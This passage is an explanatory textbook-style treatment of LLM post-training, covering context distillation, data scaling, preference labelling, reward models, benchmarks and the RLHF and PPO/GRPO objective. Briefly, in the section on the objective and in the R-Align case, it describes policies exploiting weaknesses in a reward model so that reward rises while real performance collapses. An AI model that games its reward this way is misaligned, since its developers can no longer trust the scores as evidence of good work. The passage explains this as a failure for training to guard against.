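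### Turning a prompt into parameters

Once a prompt works, a developer can train the model to behave as if the prompt were there. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, *context distillation*, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their prompt was fourteen conversations between a person and a polite, helpful and accurate assistant.

Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt would not have the same effect as putting the prompt in its context. If the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63, a model with the list in its context will continue with 64. Fine-tuning on the list makes the model more likely to produce similar texts, but does not teach it to begin its next text with 64.

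Context distillation uses the prompted model as a teacher. The developer takes passages from a large collection of ordinary text and runs the original model on them with the prompt in front, recording its probabilities for each next token. A copy of the model gets the same passages without the prompt, and training adjusts its parameters until its probabilities match. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ the passage, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the copy, the loss is

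$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the *KL divergence*, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all options, of the first probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the second. If the prompted model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two possible tokens, and the copy assigns them 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53. It falls to zero when the copy also assigns 0.8 and 0.2.

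Unlike the ordinary fine-tuning loss, this one would penalise the copy for favouring "musical" over "adventure" in the *Avatar* example if the prompted model favours "adventure".

The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many but not all of Anthropic's tests. Contractors who chatted with both seemed to slightly prefer the prompted ones. The main benefit of distillation is that it frees space in the context window, which held only 8,192 tokens in the 2021 models. Lin and colleagues put the length of a fourteen-example prompt from a later Anthropic project at about 7,000 tokens. The drawback is that nobody can read or edit the distilled version of a prompt.

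### Where more data keeps helping

Most of this evidence comes from judgements of chat answers, which are swayed by the style that a little training or a good prompt provides. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, instead used tests with known answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths version solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, comparing their answers to the same problems, preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time.

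A model can thus have a high win rate even when most of its answers are wrong, as Gudibande and colleagues had found when crowd workers rated imitations of ChatGPT. The win rates for LIMA, URIAL and the hand-written rules are good evidence about style, but much weaker evidence about whether a model can do difficult tasks.

Raghavendra and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ depends on the model and the task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/5} \approx 1.15$, raising it from 30% to about 34.5%, for example. The trend held over the range they tested, up to about 10,000 examples, but it must eventually end because accuracy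 can't exceed 100%.

GPT-4o then sorted the models' mistakes. Most of the improvement in format came from the first 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept declining as the data grew. This explains why extra data didn't help in the LIMA experiments, where ChatGPT graded general helpfulness and a few examples had already taught the style.

However, a model does not always need more data. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on 1,449 training methods that automated researchers devised to counter various kinds of misbehaviour. For seven of these kinds, the size of the training set had almost no correlation with a method's score (between −0.12 and 0.11). The methods also differed in many other ways, so adding data to any one of them might still have helped.

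### Measuring how much a model has to be told

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues respond to an objection from Raghavendra and colleagues, and to a similar one they attribute to Lambert. These critics take the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead ask how much information someone has to add to a pretrained model to reach a given score.

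Their measure, *task complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task. To measure what a pretrained model contributes, they let the program use the model's parameters without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}.$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ the program $P$ with access to those parameters. The hypothesis is then that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many tasks that would otherwise take a very long one.

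In practice, a program is a Python script together with any data it needs. It may contain a prompt, a set of training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or a small set of additional parameters to insert into the model. Software libraries don't count toward its length. The script uses the model's predictions to compress text, so that a token with probability $p$ takes up $-\log_2 p$ bits. The answer "Le petit chien", with the probabilities from the earlier example, would take up about 3.5 bits. No method can find the shortest program in general, so all the reported lengths are upper limits.

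Without such help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy to 72.2%. The shortest programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompt takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If this program was a prompt, the compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits.

Further gains required much longer programs. Raising Olmo3-32B's score by six points, to 78.4%, took about 1.2 million bits, a program some 275 times as long, and even much longer programs hardly improved on that. The smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits for its best score on GSM8K, 67.6%, and 25 million for its best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as using no commas. Even so, 5 million bits is only 625 kilobytes, while the model's pretraining data came to roughly 24 terabytes.

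Post-training changed this greatly. For the post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B and a smaller model, SmolLM3, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought little further improvement. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. They acknowledge that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the models may have needed only short programs because they had already been trained on these tasks. To separate the two explanations, they also ran the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, another language dataset.

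Their reply is convincing on the amount of information, but it also makes the hypothesis easier to defend. They set no limit on how long a "short" program may be, and they count only the finished program, not the work of finding it. A prompt of a few hundred bits may come from a search that used hundreds of labelled cases, and someone has to write or generate the thousands of solutions used to train a program of 5 million bits. For anyone deciding whether to train, that effort matters more than the file size. The two sides' results are reasonably consistent if a little information brings most of the score and the rest takes a lot of data.

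### New facts in the prompt and in the parameters

In the comparisons so far, the model mostly had the relevant knowledge already. Prompting and fine-tuning differ more when the material is new to the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and asked it questions that required an inference. For instance, after learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

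The largest difference appeared on a set of fictional celebrities from earlier research. The training texts gave a name and then a description, such as the director of a certain film, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect when its prompt contained all the texts. When it was fine-tuned on them instead, it was almost always wrong, because it chose other names that had come after a description in training.

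The next-token loss probably explains this. Training on a name followed by a description makes the description more probable after the name, but the loss doesn't require the name to become more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use either part to find the other.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other cases. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts when they belonged to a larger network of related facts. When the model knew only one fact about a category, the prompt was barely better than fine-tuning. Longer contexts also caused interference, so Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt for the largest datasets.

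Researchers have combined prompting and fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a model's prompt, had it write rephrasings of them and conclusions that follow from them, and added these to the fine-tuning data. A model trained on the expanded data often did better than one with the documents in its prompt. Like context distillation, this method uses what a model can do with a prompt to produce better training data, and the extra computation is needed once rather than at every call.

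The experiments covered a single model and relied heavily on nonsense words, so the size of the gap may well differ for real documents. But the direction of the gap fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that memorising unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate on other facts. Material that is new, changes often or has to be combined with other facts usually belongs in the prompt.

### When training is worth it

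Even someone who expects to fine-tune a model should write a prompt first, because the prompt's score on test cases is the baseline that fine-tuning has to beat.

Whether training saves money depends on the number of calls. Suppose, using invented prices, that collecting data and training cost $5,000, that input tokens cost $0.50 per million, and that training removes the need for a prompt as long as URIAL, which has 1,011 tokens. Each call then saves about a twentieth of a cent, so training pays for itself after roughly 10 million calls. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for repeated text, it takes about 100 million calls. If training instead replaces a prompt with a thousand examples of 60 tokens each, it saves 3 cents per call at the full price and pays for itself after about 170,000 calls.

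Whether to fine-tune also depends on the number of good examples available. A few dozen can show a format, but a prompt can usually do that just as well. Thousands of examples with checkable answers are a good reason to fine-tune, especially for mathematics or programming, where accuracy keeps rising after the model has learned the format.

Training is also attractive when even occasional failures are a serious problem and the developer can collect examples of the situations that cause them, as with LIMA's 30 conversations. But fine-tuning on one task doesn't confine a model to that task. Hewitt and colleagues found that a model they fine-tuned on poetry also answered ordinary questions in prose, so they advise developers to test even a narrowly tuned model as thoroughly as a general chatbot. Tuning can also make a model's answers less varied.

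A prompt is much easier to correct than a fine-tuned model. An airline that changes its baggage rules can edit one sentence in its chatbot's prompt, and staff can read the prompt to see which rules apply. If the chatbot was fine-tuned on the old rules, the airline needs new training data, another training run and another round of tests. Fine-tuning is better suited to behaviour that should rarely change, such as tone or the layout of answers.

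Most companies start from a model its developer has already post-trained, so the base model's weaknesses matter less to them. The results for Olmo3 and SmolLM3 suggest that a short prompt will achieve most of what is possible on tasks this training covered. Fine-tuning can help more on tasks the developer neglected, if the company has good examples of them.

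## Collecting preferences and training a reward model

In RLHF, people judge answers rather than write them. Developers start by collecting thousands of *preference comparisons*, each a judgement about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They then train a *reward model* on these comparisons to score any answer.

### Why people compare answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that qualities such as politeness, tone and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Comparisons also cover the model's own mistakes, which a dataset of good answers leaves out.

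Labellers could instead score each answer out of seven, but people use such scales differently. A 5 from a strict labeller may be higher praise than a 6 from a generous one. When the same person compares two answers, this difference cancels out. But a comparison doesn't show whether either answer is good. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that choices between two answers hide differences of opinion that separate ratings would preserve.

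### Collecting the comparisons

The developer first samples two or more answers to each prompt, usually from a model that has already been instruction fine-tuned. GPT-3 answered the moon-landing request with a list of further requests. If every sampled answer were like that, labellers would have no good explanation to choose, and the reward model would learn nothing about good explanations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar reason for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks: a model that never reaches a correct answer never receives a reward.

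*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the remaining steps in unusual detail. The OpenAI team wanted a model that could summarise Reddit posts. From about three million posts with a "TL;DR" by the original author, they kept 123,169 whose summaries had 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts were about relationships.

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had liked summaries that copied sentences from the text, but the researchers had not. Stiennon and colleagues therefore compared many summaries themselves before writing guidelines for labellers. The guidelines put conveying the essence of the post first, followed in rough order by clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no exact rule for weighing these qualities, which labellers were to learn from practice and feedback. The researchers paid labellers by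 the hour and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities. They then used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how sure they were.

Most pairs went to a single labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's work came from a shared pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random. On the pairs the researchers had studied most, labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time.

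One post shows why agreement wasn't higher. A bride whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. The researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which compared a model's summary with a person's, but only about 65% of the time on two summaries from the same model after reinforcement learning. Comparisons between a model's answers therefore tend to become noisier as the model improves. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to collect three times as many comparisons instead. Discarding the less confident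 labels didn't help, because even a noisy label carries some information.

### Turning choices into scores

To build a reward model, developers usually copy the fine-tuned language model, remove the layer that produces token probabilities, and add one that outputs a single number. This number, $r(x, y)$, is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The labellers never supply such numbers, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

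$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L = -\ln P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x).$$

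If the labeller preferred the first answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and a training step widens the gap a little. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is about 1.31, and the step narrows the gap by much more.

Adding 100 to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Scores also give predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If A is one point above B and B is one point above C, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

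Developers then test the reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the labeller's chosen answer the higher score. When people agree with one another only 72% of the time, an accuracy near 72% is about the best anyone can expect.

### What comparisons taught a summariser

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons. Doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Trained on all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model came close to the accuracy of a single person. Even on news articles, which it had not trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

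The reward model was also sensitive to small differences in meaning. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, while other people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher in 97.2% of cases. However, it tended to favour longer summaries.

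The team then used reinforcement learning to train language models to write summaries with high scores. Labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate those authors. In separate ratings, 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries received 7 out of 7, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the Reddit authors' own. Length explains part of the advantage, but after a correction for it, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' about 65% of the time.

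So the comparisons taught the models something that imitating Reddit users did not. It is less clear whether making comparisons was the best use of the labellers' time, because the labellers had worked for thousands of hours and the team could not afford to have them spend as long writing careful summaries for a supervised model to imitate.

### A prompt in place of the labeller

A well-prompted language model can do some of this work. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harmlessness. They had a helpful model answer harmful requests, criticise its answers against a written principle, and rewrite them. They fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, then sampled pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model.

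To compare a pair, they gave another language model the conversation, the two answers marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 principles picked at random, such as to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The prompt also contained solved examples and ended with "The answer is:". They used the language model's probability for each option as the label, so an answer could be labelled 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. If $q$ is the label for the first answer and $P$ is the reward model's prediction of it, the loss becomes $-q \ln P - (1-q)\ln(1-P)$.

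Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt improved the judgements of larger models. But the written reasoning usually ended in a firm verdict, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave better results. The final training set had 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by the model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

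Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the workers who supplied the older labels had been told simply to look for harm, which probably favoured evasive replies. The new judges were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Still, this mismatch illustrates an advantage of the method, which is that a developer can edit a principle and rerun the comparisons instead of collecting new human labels. When the assistant became too accusatory, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles and saw an improvement. People can also read all 16 principles to see what the assistant is being trained to do, which they can't do with a hundred thousand labels.

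Companies often keep their preference data private, so there is no reliable figure for how much of it now comes from models. Among openly documented models, training on AI-labelled preferences is well established. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, examined four chat models from 2023, three of which had been trained on GPT-4's preferences. Among the public datasets used in *JudgeProfile* (2026), AI models labelled UltraFeedback and Nectar, and people labelled those from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers. Some developers combine AI and human labels. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, language models received nearly the same guidelines as the human labellers, plus up to eight labelled comparisons as examples in the prompt.

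AI labels agree with human ones about as often as people agree with each other on hard material. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. The two models differ more after correcting for chance agreement, scoring 0.44 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 samples.

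The case for comparisons over scores may not apply to AI labellers. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that, on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, a model's labels matched human preferences better when it scored each answer separately than when it chose between two. One possible reason is that the order of the answers affects the choice, much as the order of examples in a prompt affects a model's output.

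### Choices without knowledge

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeller correctly preferred the second answer. Someone who didn't know who the president was could have chosen it because it was longer and sounded more careful, and would have made the same choice if the names had been swapped. The reward model receives the choice without the reason for it, so it may learn to reward the careful tone rather than the right name.

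The problem grows as people bring more specialised questions to chatbots. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting labels from the users themselves, who at least know what they wanted. Since nobody supervises them, the method estimates how attentive each user is from their history and keeps only the labels from attentive users.

Experts also disagree about which response is better. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts each labelled on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons, though some of these disagreements may be mild because the scale has five points. The Bradley-Terry loss treats all labels alike, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some reflect a stable preference, some a preference the labeller formed on the spot, and some no preference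 at all.

### One score for everyone

Even sincere labels cause problems when people want different things. Suppose that 60% of labellers prefer a short answer and 40% a detailed one. The loss is lowest when the reward model scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the detailed one. That gap accurately reflects the split, but a language model that learns to produce the highest-scoring answer will write the short one for everyone.

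*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the losses add up, since a user in the minority on formality, detail and style gets an answer that is wrong in all three respects. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also warns against treating disagreement as mere error, since several answers to a prompt may be acceptable.

Keeping each person's labels is a partial remedy. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* describes how HelpSteer2, a public dataset, first included only the average of five labellers' scores and later added the individual ones. Researchers can use individual scores to train reward models that represent a range of opinion. Fitting answers to a particular person is still hard. In the tests of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area, where guessing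 would give 50%.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Labellers are rarely representative of the people who will use the model. Of the 21 who answered a survey by Stiennon and colleagues, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and none was over 60. Developers also choose labellers for their judgement. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting them was agreement with its own researchers. That criterion makes sense for summaries, where the researchers know what they want, but is harder to defend for politics or religion.

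In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked nine models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls and compared the models' probabilities for the options with the answers of 60 groups. Their similarity score ranges from 0 for opposite extremes to 1 for identical distributions, and accounts for how far apart the options are. For example, if people split evenly between the first two of four options and the model always picks the first, half the model's answers would have to move one step out of a possible three to match, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83.

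OpenAI's base model davinci was almost equally close to conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774). text-davinci-003, which had gone through reinforcement learning, was further from both groups, especially conservatives (0.683, compared with 0.721 for liberals). It often gave nearly all its probability to a single option, including over 99% to approval of Joe Biden, while real groups are rarely so unanimous. Across the models trained on feedback, opinions shifted towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models represented people over 65, Mormons and the widowed poorly.

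These comparisons can't show how much of the shift came from preferences and how much from written answers. Ryan and colleagues tested open models after each stage. In one test, models had to guess a secret word from a conversation in which a player described it. Base models' accuracy differed by only about 1 percentage point across American, Indian and Nigerian English, but after post-training the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of the gap came from instruction fine-tuning, which in one model raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Preference training had a much smaller effect, so improving the mix of labellers would have done little to narrow this gap.

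Post-training moved the models' opinions closer to those of Americans relative to those of people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. Ryan and colleagues also had the Starling reward model, trained on GPT-4's preferences, score answers of the form "I am from [country]". It gave higher scores to English-speaking Western countries and lower ones to countries in the Middle East and Africa. In a separate test with 554 questions about countries from Reddit, it rated 99.4% of the other countries more negatively than the United States on average. AI feedback can carry a bias that no human labeller chose, though the language model trained on Starling's scores didn't seem to inherit this one.

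*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied the American polls directly to reward models. Some models matched people's opinions more closely than others, but the ranking of groups from best to worst represented was consistent across models. Switching to another developer's reward model is therefore unlikely to help the worst-represented groups.

### Testing a reward model

Held-out comparisons come from the same labellers as the training data, so they don't reveal what those labellers overlook. Public benchmarks provide an outside check. *RewardBench* (2024) used pairs of answers on chat, safety and reasoning, but the best reward models eventually scored so high that it hardly distinguished between them.

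Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. Except in the "ties" section, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Where possible, a check rather than a preference determines the good answer. For example, if the prompt says to avoid the letter u, a program verifies that the answer does. The "ties" section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

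Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best reward model and of two general chatbots used as judges.

| Section | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Exact instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
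| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

A specialised model with 8 billion parameters beat much more capable chatbots overall, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead at maths. All three scored lowest on exact instructions. Stronger chatbots have appeared since, but judging is still difficult in newer fields. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well models judge the work of agents that operate a computer. It gives 90% accuracy as a common minimum for using a judge in training, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

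A reward model that scores well on a benchmark won't necessarily train a good language model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers written by another model, and benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the chosen answers (0.87). The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, and some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using that reward model directly.

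*R-Align* (2026) describes a starker case, in which two reward models scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers then used each to train a language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. But in one run, the language model's performance on general questions, science, programming and instruction following collapsed.

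## Training the model against the reward

A reward model scores the quality of answers but doesn't write them. In the last stage of RLHF, developers use these scores to change the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

### The objective

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, an action is a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer. Lambert explains that this is simpler than ordinary reinforcement learning in several ways. A program learning to balance a pole starts with random movements, and each movement changes the situation it faces next. A language model starts out capable, answers one prompt, gets one score for the whole answer, and moves on to an unrelated prompt.

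Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy samples. The second is the *KL penalty*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the *reference model*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually straight after instruction fine-tuning. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when moving further away would raise the average score.

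Liu and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The reward model learned from comparisons between answers like the fine-tuned model's, so its scores are least reliable for text very different from those answers.

In practice, the program subtracts the penalty from each answer's score:

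$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give an answer, the reward for that answer falls by 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points. The reward for an answer that has become less likely rises a little. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the net penalty is β times the KL divergence.

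### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates one or more answers to each, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the penalties from the scores. No person has to read these answers, so training can use far more of them than labellers could compare.

The program then has to work out how to change the parameters, θ, to raise the average reward. The *policy gradient* gives the direction. Leaving out the prompt, the average reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) R(y)$. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$, its gradient is

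$$\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

($R$ also depends on θ through the penalty, but that contribution averages to zero.) We can't sum over all possible answers, but the last expression is an average over answers sampled from the policy, so we can estimate it from a batch of them. The term $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)$ is the direction in which a fine-tuning step on answer $y$ would move the parameters. The policy gradient therefore amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own answers, each weighted by its reward.

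Raw rewards make poor weights because a positive reward makes even a bad response more likely. In an example from Yang's lecture, one summary of a news story says an earthquake hit San Francisco, causing minor damage but no injuries, and gets a reward of 8.0. Another says the Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires, and gets 1.2. Training on these raw rewards would push up the probability of both summaries. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the score they would expect for that prompt, and call the difference the *advantage*. With a baseline of 4.6, the advantages are 3.4 and −3.4, so the step makes the second summary less likely. Subtracting a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average, but makes an estimate from a small batch much less noisy.

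*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, gets its baseline from an additional model, the *critic*, which learns to predict the scores. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without a critic. It samples a group of $N$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j.$$

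The two earthquake summaries form a group with an average score of 4.6. The original GRPO subtracts this average from each score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

PPO's other feature is *clipping*, which limits how much the policy can change in one round. Sampling is slow, so developers like to use a batch for several updates, but after the first update the answers come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled, and maximises

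$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

A typical ε is 0.2. Suppose a token in an answer with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.30 before the update. Raising it to 0.36 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.24. GRPO uses the same clipping. Clipping restrains how far the model moves in each round of updates, whereas the KL penalty restrains its total distance from the reference model.

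The score can come from a program instead of a reward model. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the program checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. The rest of the step stays the same.

### Where perfect training would end

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

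The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, with these probabilities and rewards:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
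| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their total of 2.15 gives the third row. The average reward rises from 0.50 to 1.06, with a KL divergence of 0.30. With β = 0.25, the average reward reaches 1.94, but the divergence is 2.02. The lower β is a good choice if answer C really is the best, but if the reward model scored C too high by mistake, the policy will still give that answer 95% of the time.

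The formula multiplies the reference probability, so an answer whose reference probability is zero stays at zero, however high its reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same fact in a proof: any finite limit on the KL divergence rules out answers that the reference model never gives.

A real language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the practical obstacle is sampling. If the example had a fourth answer with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 10, the best policy with β = 1 would give that answer about half the time. But training can only reinforce answers that the policy writes, and with eight samples per prompt, this one would appear about once in 1,250 visits to the prompt.

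*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in a Llama model trained on maths problems. When the answers to a problem were all wrong or all right, every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from that problem. This happened with roughly half of the problems in each batch.

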